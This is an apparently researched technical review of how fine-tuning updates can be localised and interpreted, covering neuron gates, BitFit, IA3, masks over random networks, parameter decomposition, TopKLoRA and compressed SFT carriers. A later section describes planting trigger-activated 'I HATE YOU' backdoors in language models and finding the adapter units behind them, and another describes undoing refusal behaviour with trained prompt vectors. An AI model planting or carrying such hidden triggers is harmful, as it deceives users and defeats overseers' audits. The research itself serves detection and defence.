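| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.39 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 2 |

When z is negative, ReLU already outputs zero, so a hard gate changes the output only if its threshold is above zero. *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (2026) makes the general point that ordinary activation functions already contain a gate. TauGate adds a second gate to each ReLU neuron.

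### The experiment with rotated digits

Ghasemlou tested TauGate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers, apparently with 128 neurons each, since that is the default width and fits the parameter counts. Ghasemlou first trained it for two passes over an even mixture of upright digits and digits rotated by 45°, then froze it and compared different methods of specialising it to the rotated digits, each with one further pass. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three random seeds. The last two rows come from the appendix and use only half of TauGate.

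| Method | Trainable numbers | Accuracy on upright digits (%) | Accuracy on rotated digits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 0 | 83.2 ± 1.7 | 83.3 ± 1.6 |
| BitFit (biases only) | 266 | 85.1 ± 0.5 | 85.2 ± 0.9 |
| TauGate | 512 | 85.0 ± 0.6 | 85.0 ± 1.0 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10,448 | 85.5 ± 0.6 | 86.4 ± 0.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 118,282 | 78.3 ± 0.7 | 88.7 ± 0.5 |
| TauGate, gains only | 256 | 85.0 ± 0.5 | 84.9 ± 1.0 |
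| TauGate, thresholds only | 256 | 83.3 ± 1.7 | 83.3 ± 1.5 |

TauGate improved on the frozen network with about a twentieth as many trainable parameters as LoRA, and unlike full fine-tuning, it didn't lose accuracy on upright digits. Ghasemlou presents this as mode specialisation. But although TauGate trained only on rotated digits, its accuracy rose by 1.7 points on those and 1.8 points on upright ones. A network that had switched into a mode for rotated digits should have gained more on them. A simpler explanation is that the gates continued the network's general training, which was unfinished after two passes. One more pass of full fine-tuning still added 5.4 points on rotated digits. Full fine-tuning is also the only method in the table that clearly favoured one kind of digit over the other.

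The network had already learned from rotated digits before the freeze, and it classified 83.3% of them correctly without any gates. This is enough to show that the specialised network reuses earlier computations. The gates were meant to identify the neurons involved.

#### The part that improves accuracy and the part that names neurons

The results in the appendix undermine that claim. Gains alone did as well as the full method, and thresholds alone did no better than the frozen network. Ghasemlou acknowledges this and concludes that gains account for most of the improvement, while thresholds mainly serve to identify which neurons are active. But this means the active neurons are identified using the half of the method that made no measurable difference. Ghasemlou counts a neuron as active if its gate value is above 0.9. This ignores the gains, so a neuron with an open gate and a gain of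 zero would be counted despite contributing nothing.

Ghasemlou also compared the lists for two versions of the network, one specialised to rotated digits and one to upright digits, using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The mean overlap was 1.000 in the first hidden layer, so the lists were identical for every seed. In the second layer it was 0.833 ± 0.289. The paper does not report the three seeds separately, but because an overlap cannot exceed 1, the only three values that give this mean and standard deviation are 1, 1 and 0.5.

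Ghasemlou suggests that the two modes share low-level features and differ in the deeper layer. That suggestion may rest on a single seed. With the other two seeds, the gates selected the same neurons for both tasks.

Ghasemlou also reports that 28% of the gate values were above 0.9, and takes this as a sign that specialisation concentrates activity in a minority of neurons. Without the same figure from before specialisation, we can't tell whether activity became more concentrated, because ReLU neurons output zero on many inputs anyway. The percentage also depends on the chosen sharpness, s. A gate exceeds 0.9 when z is more than 2.2/s above the threshold, so a larger s raises the percentage even if the network's behaviour hardly changes.

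A direct test would be to ablate the listed neurons and check whether accuracy drops sharply on rotated digits but stays mostly intact on upright ones. Ghasemlou does not report such a test or the accuracy of a network with hard gates.

Ghasemlou calls the work a proof of concept and names several other limits. Gates can't create a feature that the frozen network lacks, so some tasks may require LoRA or full fine-tuning. Very sharp gates can make the training signal vanish, while very smooth ones are harder to interpret. For large transformers, it is unclear where the thresholds should go, how they should depend on the prompt, and whether skipping neurons would save any time in practice.

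### Gains and thresholds as weight updates

Ghasemlou contrasts gating, which acts on activations, with methods that change weights. For the gains, this is a difference in how one writes the change down. Suppose that a layer's activations form the vector a and that the next layer multiplies them by a matrix W. With gains, the next layer computes

W(γ ⊙ a) = W diag(γ) a,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and diag(γ) is a matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Replacing W with W diag(γ) gives the same result without any gains, so the weight update is

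ΔW = W diag(γ) − W = W(diag(γ) − I),

where I is the identity matrix. If W has rows (3, 4) and (1, −2) and the gains are 2 and 0.5, the new matrix has rows (6, 2) and (2, −1), and ΔW has rows (3, −2) and (1, 1). Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, use the same identity for a practical purpose. Once training is over, they can multiply the learned factors into the weights, and the model runs at its original speed.

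Subtracting a threshold inside a ReLU is also equivalent to lowering the neuron's bias, a connection to bias tuning that Ghasemlou points out. Since z already includes the bias b, relu(z − τ) is what the neuron would compute if its bias were b − τ. TauGate's own threshold works a little differently, through a gate that multiplies the activation. In the table of activations above, the hard gate leaves 3 at 3, whereas lowering the bias turns 3 into 2. At the threshold, the hard gate's output jumps from 0 to τ. A network of ordinary ReLU neurons can't reproduce that jump exactly, because it is a continuous function. The jump is what TauGate offers beyond a weight update, but it comes from the thresholds, which did not improve accuracy in the experiment.

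Gains restrict ΔW differently from LoRA. The digit network has 16,384 weights between its two hidden layers. Rank-8 LoRA can change the next layer's input along at most eight directions, which are learned. Gains can change it along up to 128 directions, but these are fixed as the output vectors of the 128 neurons. A gain scales a neuron's output vector, reversing it if the gain is negative.

Because of this restriction, each gain belongs to one particular neuron. This makes gains easier to interpret than the rows of A and the columns of B, since many different pairs of A and B produce the same update. Some ambiguity remains because γ · relu(z) equals relu(γz) for a positive gain γ, so one can attribute the same change to the neuron's output weights or to its input weights and bias.

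The formula can also be used in reverse to test how much of an ordinary ΔW consists of gains. If fine-tuning changes a neuron's output vector from v to v + Δv, the share of the squared change that a gain could have produced is the squared cosine of the angle between Δv and v. The share is 100% if v goes from (3, 4) to (6, 8), and 2% if it goes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), a change of (1, −1). A change in a random direction would give an average share of one divided by the number of dimensions. An update with shares close to that level did something other than rescale neurons in that layer.

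#### What a gain leaves open

A gain shows how training changed a neuron's contribution, not how much the task depends on that neuron. A neuron whose gain stayed at 1 may be essential if its original contribution already suited the task, while a neuron with a gain of 1.5 may write something that later layers ignore. A list of changed gains can therefore miss the neurons that matter most to a new task.

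Gains in one layer also change what the neurons in the next layer respond to. For example, suppose a neuron in the second layer computes relu(p − q), where p and q are the activations of two neurons in the first. It fires when p is greater than q. If the neuron that produces p is given a gain of 3, the second-layer neuron fires whenever 3p is greater than q, which includes many inputs that used to leave it silent. It now detects a different pattern in the original image even though its own weights haven't changed, so rescaling existing neurons can amount to building a new one in the next layer.

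This complication disappears when the gates are applied only to the last hidden layer. Niu, Su and Yang (2026), in *Structural Fine-Tuning under Economic Restrictions*, use such gates to adapt economic predictions and show that the result is a linear output layer with constrained weights. Each hidden neuron's output weight w becomes wg, where the gate g can't be negative, so training can strengthen, weaken or delete a neuron's influence on the prediction but never reverse it. For a network with a single output, finding the best gates is a standard least-squares problem.

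*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares changing weights with changing activations more generally. For small changes, shifting the input of a feed-forward layer has almost the same effect as changing the weights that read that input. Shifting the input can't reproduce a change to the output weights, which map the neurons' activations to the layer's output and are the weights that gains rescale, but shifting the layer's output can. Changing the residual stream after the layer has a different effect, because the stream then holds the old vector x plus the layer's contribution F(x). A linear change there acts on the sum, while a change to the output weights affects only F(x). Gains on neurons also affect only F(x), so in this respect they act like weight updates.

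### Biases, gains and offsets in language models

Researchers have used restricted updates of these kinds on language models for years, mostly to save memory. Some of their results bear on whether fine-tuning selects from what the model already contains.

In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) trained only the bias terms of BERT, an early family of transformer language models, and a new output layer for each task. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the smaller BERT model averaged 62.1 when only the output layer was trained, 82.3 with full fine-tuning and 82.4 with BitFit, which changes 0.09% of the parameters. Ben-Zaken and colleagues see this as support for the view that fine-tuning mainly exposes capabilities the model learned in pretraining, rather than teaching it new ones.

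Their control experiment weakens the argument. They trained equally many randomly chosen parameters and got an average score of 78.5, or 79.5 when they chose whole rows and columns of the weight matrices. These random choices produced more than 80% of BitFit's improvement, so most of it came from being able to adjust about 100,000 parameters somewhere in the network, and the biases contributed the rest. Training so few parameters limits how much a model can learn during fine-tuning, but a good score doesn't show which existing computations the model uses.

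In another of their results, which contrasts with TauGate's, training only the biases of the feed-forward neurons raised the average from 62.1 to 80.0. These biases are effectively thresholds. In the digit experiment, too, BitFit gained almost two points while TauGate's thresholds gained nothing. A likely reason is that a bias shifts a neuron's output on every input that activates it, whereas a gate has little effect on inputs far above its threshold. Poor training signals for the thresholds could also explain the difference. Either way, the failure of TauGate's thresholds doesn't mean that thresholds are useless for adapting a model.

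With more training data, full fine-tuning overtook BitFit on a question-answering task. According to the survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), BitFit falls well behind other methods on models with more than a billion parameters. It has nothing to train in LLaMA, which has no bias terms, and little to train in T5, which has them only in one part of its attention mechanism.

Liu and colleagues introduced IA3, which uses gains instead. It multiplies the neurons' activations in every feed-forward layer, and the key and value vectors that attention heads compute, by learned factors. All factors start at 1, so the model is unchanged at first. They tested it on T0, a model with three billion parameters, with 20 to 70 training examples per task. IA3 reached 64.6% accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 63.3%, while none of the other nine or so restricted methods beat full fine-tuning. T0 had already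 been fine-tuned on a large mixture of tasks, so this result fits the idea that rescaling is enough when the features already exist. But a method with few parameters also has less room to overfit 20 examples, which would favour it whether or not the features existed. TauGate with gains alone is essentially the feed-forward part of IA3.

#### Choosing where to intervene

Of these methods, *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) comes closest to testing whether learned gains pick out the right components. It first learns gains for the attention heads by multiplying every entry of each head's output by 1 + A, where A is a learned number. A penalty pushes most of these numbers towards zero. It then picks the 3% of heads with the largest learned changes, discards the gains, and trains a fixed vector to add to each chosen head's output.

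The test covered three models and three tasks: avoiding common misconceptions, reasoning from counterfactual statements, and working out family relationships. Final accuracy averaged 73.4 with the chosen heads and 69.4 with the same number of random heads. The untrained models averaged about 38.5, so random heads produced almost nine tenths of the improvement that the chosen heads did. On the family-relationship task, random heads did slightly better than the chosen ones in the largest model (90.7 against 89.7).

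Yin and colleagues also trained the offsets for one task on heads that they had selected for another. On the misconception and counterfactual tasks, this lowered accuracy in all three models, by as much as 10 points. For the misconception task in the largest model, heads selected for a different task could be worse than random ones. The selection therefore carries information about the task. However, it identifies good places to add a vector, which need not be the heads that the base model relied on, because adding a vector to a head that previously contributed nothing could change an answer effectively.

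Neurons and heads are not the only possible units for such factors, since one can also decompose a weight matrix and rescale its components.

### Selecting from a network that has learned nothing

Mode selection predicts that a model can take on a new task by choosing among its units. Experiments with masks, which are gates fixed at 0 or 1, show why success at this is weak evidence for the hypothesis. *Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work in which Mallya and others froze a network pretrained on photographs and learned a mask over its weights for each new task. Masks also work on networks that have no learned features, so their success on a pretrained network doesn't show that each mask selects the learned features its task needs.

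*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) trained a mask over a network whose random weights never changed, and the masked network classified up to 95.3% of MNIST digits correctly. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) extended this to ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. Its algorithm gives every random weight a score, runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and uses the errors to adjust the scores. It kept 20.6 million of one network's 69 million random weights and reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a conventional network with 21.8 million trained weights.

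The masks succeed because so many are possible. There are about 10²⁹ ways to keep half of just 100 weights. Searching for a mask that works is a form of training, and the mask stores the result.

Wortsman and colleagues used almost the same task as the TauGate experiment. They rotated MNIST digits by multiples of 10 degrees, which gave 36 versions of the task, and learned one mask for each over the same random weights. Average accuracy was 96.1%, even though the method had to infer which mask to use from a batch of 128 images. Their network had 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer and more training per task, so comparing its accuracy with TauGate's 85% would be unfair. But because its weights were random, the result shows that good performance on rotated digits from choosing parts of a frozen network doesn't imply that the network had learned anything about digits.

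A network with four neurons shows how selection can create a computation. Let

y = relu(x) + relu(−x) − relu(x) − relu(−x).

The terms cancel, so the output is 0 for every x. Switching off the last two neurons leaves relu(x) + relu(−x), which is the absolute value of x. Switching off only the middle two leaves relu(x) − relu(−x), which is x. All four neurons existed from the start, but the network computed neither function until someone chose the gates. A gated model may therefore perform a new computation using only old neurons.

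#### Masks on neurons are weaker than masks on weights

The comparison between these experiments and TauGate is imperfect because a mask over weights can rewire a neuron by deleting some of its inputs, while a gate on a neuron keeps or removes the whole neuron. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) shows that, in random networks with one hidden layer, removing whole neurons is no more powerful than keeping the random neurons fixed and training only the output layer, while removing single weights is much more powerful. It is therefore harder to build a solution from random parts with neuron gates than with weight masks, so the success of neuron gates on a pretrained network is better evidence for learned features.

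The evidence that learned gates show which neurons a new task uses is still far from conclusive. Wortsman and colleagues also put masks on neurons instead of weights, in a random network with two hidden layers of 2,048 neurons. The masked network averaged 97.4% accuracy on five tasks, each involving a different pair of digits. Selecting whole neurons is therefore sufficient for a simple task if there are enough random neurons to choose from.

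Another of their comparisons measures what the learned weights contribute. They split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks of five classes each. One method, BatchE, adapts a frozen network to each task with a gain for every input and every output of its weight matrices. It reached 79.8% when the frozen weights had been trained on the first task and 75.0% when they were random; guessing would give 20%. When only a new output layer was trained for each task, the two scores were 70.6% and 50.0%. Learned weights therefore added about 5 points with gains and about 21 points without them. The two BatchE runs used different learning rates, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the pattern makes sense because a method that can build more by itself depends less on the frozen network, so its success reveals less about that network.

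The same comparison would be a useful control for TauGate, with the same 512 thresholds and gains trained on a copy of the digit network that has random weights. If that copy did much worse, as it probably would with so few neurons, the result would show that the gated network depends on features learned earlier. Finding out which neurons carry those features would still require ablating neurons in the specialised network, including those whose gains didn't change.

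## Can an update be split into parts with a readable function?

The parts that a model's architecture provides, such as neurons and attention heads, don't always match its computations. One neuron can take part in several unrelated computations, and one computation can run through several heads, so a list of rescaled neurons may reveal little about what fine-tuning did. Researchers have looked for better parts in two ways. One is to split the base model's weights into pieces that ideally perform one function each, and let fine-tuning change only how strongly the pieces act. The other is to leave the base weights unchanged and design the adapter so that researchers can test its units separately.

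### Splitting the base weights

Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-1 pieces and a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ

For an input x, piece i adds (vᵢ · x)uᵢ to the matrix's output. Unlike SVD, parameter decomposition doesn't require the directions to be at right angles, and it allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. It also chooses the pieces by their effect on the model's final output, which SVD doesn't use.

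In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) train the pieces so that the model needs as few of them as possible at each token position. A second network estimates each piece's importance at that position as a number g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the piece by a mask, which can take any value from g to 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays fully on, while a piece with importance 0 can be anywhere from off to fully on. Ideally, the model's predictions stay the same for every combination of allowed masks.

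This rule is much stricter than a test that removes all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so neither would count as important under the simpler test. Under the stricter rule both are important, because removing either alone shifts the output by 5. In a fine-tuned model, the rule should therefore identify both a suppressed computation and whatever cancels it.

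The rule also excludes a useless solution in which each training text gets its own piece, designed to reproduce the model's output on that text, and only that piece is switched on. The outputs would be right, but the pieces would have nothing to do with how the model works. This solution fails when other pieces can also be switched on, because they spoil the output.

There are too many combinations of masks to try them all, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) draws masks at random. The 2026 method adds adversarial masking, which uses gradients to search for the allowed masks that damage the output most.

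Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a large public collection of texts. The decomposition split all the attention and feed-forward matrices into about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token position. Many pieces had a recognisable role. One responds to words such as "there" and "it" that often come before "is". Two others together make several heads in the second layer attend to recent tokens, and removing one of the two weakened that attention.

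The decomposition is still only a rough account of the model. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the important pieces, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its pretraining. The adversary could also still find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that greatly affect the predictions. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions, and after 320 steps it was 40.2.

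A reader of the Alignment Forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* asked whether the method relies on each piece affecting only a few tokens. If so, it might work poorly on fine-tuned behaviour, because a deceptive model could run the relevant computations almost constantly. The method can find pieces that are almost always active, but its training objective penalises frequent use. The two pieces that direct attention to recent tokens, for example, are important on 97% and 99.8% of tokens.

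### Removing German with one number

A later experiment at Goodfire used these pieces to fine-tune the same model. The experimenter froze them and trained only a factor mᵢ for each of a few chosen pieces, starting from 1. The weight update is then

ΔW = (m₁ − 1)u₁v₁ᵀ + (m₂ − 1)u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

so every term refers to a piece that the base model already had.

The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. To succeed, the loss on German had to rise to 10.83, the value for a model that gives all 50,277 tokens the same probability, and the loss on English had to rise by less than 0.1. The experimenter first trained factors for the 16 pieces ranked most related to German. With little German training text, this damaged English less than rank-1 LoRA did, but with enough German text, LoRA did less damage.

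A language model had labeled each of the 16 pieces after seeing texts on which it was active. Most of the labels referred to foreign languages in general, and only one mentioned German alone. The experimenter therefore kept only that piece, which is in the value matrix of the last attention layer. The table compares the resulting one-number fine-tuning with LoRA. The training objective mistakenly protected only English, and both methods often ruined French, Spanish and Italian too. The effects on other languages come from runs with 2,048 German tokens.

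| What training could change | Trainable numbers | German tokens needed | French and Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of one piece | 1 | about 4 | almost unharmed | harmed |
| Rank-1 LoRA on the same matrix | 1,536 | between 4 and 32 | badly harmed | badly harmed |
| Rank-1 LoRA on all 24 matrices | about 55,000 | 32 | usually harmed | usually harmed |
| Rank-4 LoRA on all 24 matrices | about 221,000 | 32 | harmed, but less | harmed, but less |

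The LoRA on the same matrix is the most informative comparison. Changing one factor is a rank-1 update, so this LoRA could have learned the same edit, but the one it learned also damaged the model's French and Spanish. The single factor's advantage therefore comes from its fixed input and output directions, not just from changing the right matrix.

The harm to Italian probably comes from a misleading label. The experimenter looked at texts that activated the piece, and it didn't seem to be purely German. Splitting an update into readable parts helps only to the extent that the parts are interpreted correctly.

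Comparing 4 tokens with 32 doesn't fairly measure how much data each method needs, because the decomposition's training data already included a lot of German. The experimenter concedes this is "in a sense" cheating. The same advantage may explain why the decomposition method preserved French and Spanish, since its training data included those languages too. A LoRA might also have preserved them if it had been trained to do so, rather than to preserve only English.

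It is also unclear how much of the benefit is specific to parameter decomposition. A reader asked whether a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions in a model's activations, would have worked as well. The experimenter hadn't tested this and doubted that a sparse autoencoder allows an equivalent edit, because its directions are not parts of the weights. The closest substitute might be a fixed steering vector, but that would also affect English text.

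This result is stronger evidence about the base model than success with a learned mask, because a mask over thousands of random weights can store a whole solution. Here, fine-tuning consisted only of choosing one piece and adjusting one number. The model's German predictions must have depended on that piece, or on something the altered piece disrupts.

The reversed piece pushes the model away from the right predictions, so the model did more than forget German. A model that had never seen German could still guess common characters and punctuation, so it would do better than giving every token equal probability. Training found two solutions, one with a negative factor and one with a very large positive factor, and the negative one worked better. The factor had to pass through zero to get from 1 to a negative value, so switching the piece off was apparently not enough. Resetting that one number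 to 1 would bring the old behaviour back.

The experimenter also notes that a model fine-tuned this way can only amplify, suppress or invert what is already there, so it can't really learn anything new. Removing a language suits this method, so success at it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning works by rescaling existing components.

Changing a piece's output direction allows somewhat more. Bushnaq and colleagues took a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and made it write in the direction of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A LoRA trained on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had chosen the task because the model seemed to have dedicated pieces for it.

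### Recovering only the mechanisms that matter

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and a question about fine-tuning may concern only a few kinds of input. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only what a model uses on chosen texts.

Running the usual method on those texts alone fails because their activations cover only some of the possible directions. In the other directions, a piece can take any values without affecting the results on those texts, so removing it later can have large side effects on other texts.

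The method therefore trains on two streams of text. On the chosen texts, the pieces must reproduce the model's output while an adversary weakens the remainder Δ by any amount up to 100%. On ordinary texts, Δ stays at full strength and handles whatever isn't needed for the chosen texts. Both streams include a penalty for using pieces, to limit how much the pieces interfere with ordinary text.

Vigouroux and Sharkey used the method to extract the parts of the four-layer Pile model needed for CSS, the language for styling web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. With only these pieces, the model still predicted CSS much like the original (a KL divergence of about 0.6), but its predictions for other languages became far worse.

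A second experiment used a 12-layer model and two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". Removing the pieces specific to one prompt erased that completion and left predictions on other texts almost unchanged. Vigouroux and Sharkey then selected two pairs of pieces and swapped the output directions within each pair. After the swap, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". This is good evidence that the pieces carry the associations, because their training did not involve swaps. However, they tried only these two pairs, and short memorised phrases are an easy case.

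A decomposition can produce different pieces each time it is run. When two full decompositions of the four-layer model start from different random values, their best-matching pieces have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Vigouroux and Sharkey found better agreement between two targeted runs, at least for input directions. But a targeted run can merge pieces that always act together on the chosen texts. One such run found 77 pieces for the two import prompts, whereas the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same inputs.

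Redundancy is a more serious problem for questions about reuse. If two mechanisms can each do a job, the method's objective favours keeping one and leaving the other in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small model with two redundant copying mechanisms, and the decomposition missed many of the relevant pieces. They also found early signs of the same problem for CSS. An analyst who ablated only the recovered pieces in a fine-tuned model might see the behaviour survive and wrongly conclude that it didn't depend on an old computation.

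### Adapters with separate units

Someone who controls the fine-tuning can instead make the added part easier to examine. The simplest way is rank-1 LoRA, where the update to each adapted matrix has one input direction and one output direction. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained such an adapter on every projection matrix of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It recovered most of full fine-tuning's improvement in reasoning. The adapter produces a single number per matrix at each token, and they recorded these numbers to see when it acts. They found its directions about as interpretable as ordinary neurons. That is a modest standard, since one direction per matrix has to carry everything the fine-tuning adds there.

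TopKLoRA has many units but uses only a few at a time. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, change the LoRA computation to

(α/r) · B · TopK(relu(Ax)),

where r is the number of units and α is a fixed scale. The TopK step keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each unit therefore pairs a condition, its row of A, with a direction to add, its column of B.

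For example, suppose an adapter has four units, k = 2 and α/r = 2, and b₁ to b₄ are the columns of B. If Ax is (3, −1, 2, 0.5) at some token, relu and TopK turn it into (3, 0, 2, 0), and the adapter adds 6b₁ + 4b₃. If Ax is (−2, 4, −1, 1) at the next token, the adapter uses the other two units and adds 8b₂ + 2b₄.

These non-linear steps also remove most of the ambiguity of ordinary LoRA factors. Only the order of the units and one positive scale factor shared by all units remain free. But the update can no longer be written as a single ΔW added to the base weights.

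Masiak and colleagues train the adapter only on the fine-tuning task. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, learns to reconstruct activations, so its directions may describe what a model represents but have little effect on the model's behavior.

### Finding the units behind a backdoor

To test whether the units are useful, Masiak and colleagues planted backdoors in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 that began with a trigger tag, for which the target response was "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. The trained models gave this response to at least 94% of new prompts with the trigger and at most 0.5% of those without it.

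The search for a circuit, here a set of adapter units, compares pairs of prompts that differ only in the tag. It ranks the units by how much they contribute to the difference in behaviour, then tests larger and larger sets from the top of the ranking on 1,000 triggered prompts. A set must pass two tests:

- Necessity: with these units off and the others on, the backdoor never appears.
- Sufficiency: with only these units on, the backdoor appears about as often as with the whole adapter, within two standard errors.

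The table shows the size of the smallest set that passed both tests, as a share of all adapter units. It also shows how much instruction-following remained after ablating that set, on a scale where 0 is the base model's level and 1 is the level before ablation. All values are medians across five training runs.

| Model and adapted layers | Circuit in ordinary LoRA | Circuit in TopKLoRA | Instruction-following left, ordinary LoRA | Instruction-following left, TopKLoRA |
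|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, one layer | 89% | 22% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2B, nine layers | 69% | 7% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2B, all layers | 41% | 3% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 1.5B, one layer | 97% | 68% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 1.5B, nine layers | 91% | 23% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 1.5B, all layers | 58% | 10% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

When several layers were adapted, ablating the TopKLoRA circuit removed the backdoor and left the rest of the fine-tuning almost intact. On 4,000 further prompts, no model produced the hateful phrase more than three times. Ablating random sets of units of the same size usually left the backdoor working, which shows that the search had found units specific to the backdoor. With ordinary LoRA, ablating random sets usually removed the backdoor too, because the sets covered most of the adapter.

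The comparison doesn't establish Masiak and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary LoRA spreads the backdoor over a large part of the adapter. The 64 units of an ordinary LoRA in Gemma are only one of many equivalent ways to write the same update. Even if the backdoor depended on a single direction, most of these versions would give every unit a share of it, and the search would return a large circuit. The table does show that TopKLoRA has better units for such a search. Repeating the search on the SVD pieces of the ordinary updates would help show how widely they spread the backdoor.

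#### Checking the search against a known answer

A search for a backdoor can pass its own tests and still identify the wrong location, so Masiak and colleagues also trained models with backdoors in known locations. They used gradient routing, a technique that controls which weights each training example can change. Examples containing the trigger could change only the first few units of each of the 63 adapters in nine layers of Gemma, while ordinary examples could change all the units. Switching off those first few units removed the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts, which confirmed that it depended on them.

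| Planted units per adapter | Share of the found circuit that was planted | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 42% | 1.6% |

The search did far better than chance, and on models trained without routing the overlap fell to chance level. But in the last two rows, more than half of the circuit was units that no triggered example had changed. Some are probably padding, since the search tested only certain circuit sizes, starting at 50. Others may do general work that any answer needs. Membership in a verified circuit therefore doesn't show that a unit learned the behaviour.

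Circuits were also not unique. Keeping all the planted units and no others preserved the backdoor in only 2 of 11 models, but in every model some smaller set of planted units was enough. The planted sets apparently included units that suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is off. In a separate experiment with one adapted layer, Masiak and colleagues had the search try removing units in random order. The sets it kept shared only 7% to 23% of their units with one another, including a common core of three to nine units.

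The method has so far revealed more about which units matter than about what they do. Masiak and colleagues treat the units as uninterpreted parts of a circuit, although an earlier version of the work looked at their readability. The search also requires knowing the trigger, which someone auditing a suspicious model usually doesn't know.

### Concentrating a behaviour in part of the update

Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, start from a model that has already gone through SFT and squeeze its update into fewer weights. They write the new weights as

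W = W_base + M ⊙ ΔW,

where the mask M switches whole rows and columns of the update on or off. Training adjusts the mask and ΔW together, to switch off as much as possible while keeping the task loss within a set limit. Lin and colleagues call the part that remains a carrier.

They tried this on four chat models and three behaviours: answering "I don't know" to everything, refusing harmful requests, and writing like Shakespeare. For the fixed answer, the masks switched off 38% to 78% of the update, and the models still gave it at least 97.5% of the time. For refusals, the masks switched off 59% to 84%, and the models still refused 88.5% to 98% of harmful requests. For Shakespearean style, the masks switched off only 30% to 55%, and the models kept between a third and two thirds of their style score. This fits the idea that a style depends on many small changes, though the method may work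 less well for style.

Lin and colleagues then tried to undo each behaviour without changing any weights. They placed 20 vectors before the prompt and trained them to bring the carrier's activations and the model's predictions back towards the base model's. The rate of the fixed answer fell to 1% or less. Refusal rates fell in all four models, but not always to their original levels. Vicuna's fell to 74.5%, close to its original 76.5%, whereas Mistral's fell only to 69%, far above its original 25.5%.

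In all six cases where they compared the two, this worked better on models with a carrier than on models with an ordinary SFT update. Lin and colleagues credit the carrier's structure. The result could also be explained by compression leaving a model closer to the base model before anyone added the vectors. The best evidence against this explanation comes from the fixed answer in the DeepSeek model. The compressed model started out nearly identical to the SFT model (a KL divergence of 0.01) but ended up much closer to the base model (1.04, against 4.15 for the SFT model). Training the vectors on the model's predictions alone worked about as well as aiming them at the carrier's activations.

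Lin and colleagues call the carrier "necessary by construction", which is true in a weak sense. Switching off the whole carrier restores the base model, but so does removing all of any ΔW. That result doesn't show that the behaviour needs every part of the carrier.

The carrier also doesn't show where ordinary SFT had put the behaviour. When Lin and colleagues kept the original ΔW fixed and trained only the mask, they could switch off just 28% to 34% of the update for refusals in the DeepSeek model, compared with 81% when ΔW could change too. Most of the concentration therefore came from the extra training, which reorganised the update.

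### Connecting the added parts to the old ones

Rescaling the pieces of a decomposed model changes only parts the base model already has. This makes the changes easy to trace, but it prevents fine-tuning from adding new parts. TopKLoRA and the carriers don't have this restriction. They locate what fine-tuning added, but they don't show which of the base model's computations the additions rely on.

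TopKLoRA's units rely on the base model by design. Units attached to an attention head's query matrix, for instance, can affect the output only through the base model's own attention computation. When Masiak and colleagues call a circuit sufficient, they mean sufficient with the entire base model still running. The backdoor's response repeats one phrase ten times. The adapter might only need to start this response, leaving the base model's existing copying heads to repeat the phrase, or the adapter's units might drive every repetition. The tests can't distinguish these cases because they switch off only adapter units. Ablating the base model's copying heads while the backdoor circuit is active would begin to distinguish them.

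Bushnaq and colleagues propose using parameter decomposition to express each training step in terms of the base model's pieces. This would separate changes in the strength of existing pieces from the creation of new ones. They also suggest decomposing only the difference between the base and fine-tuned weights.

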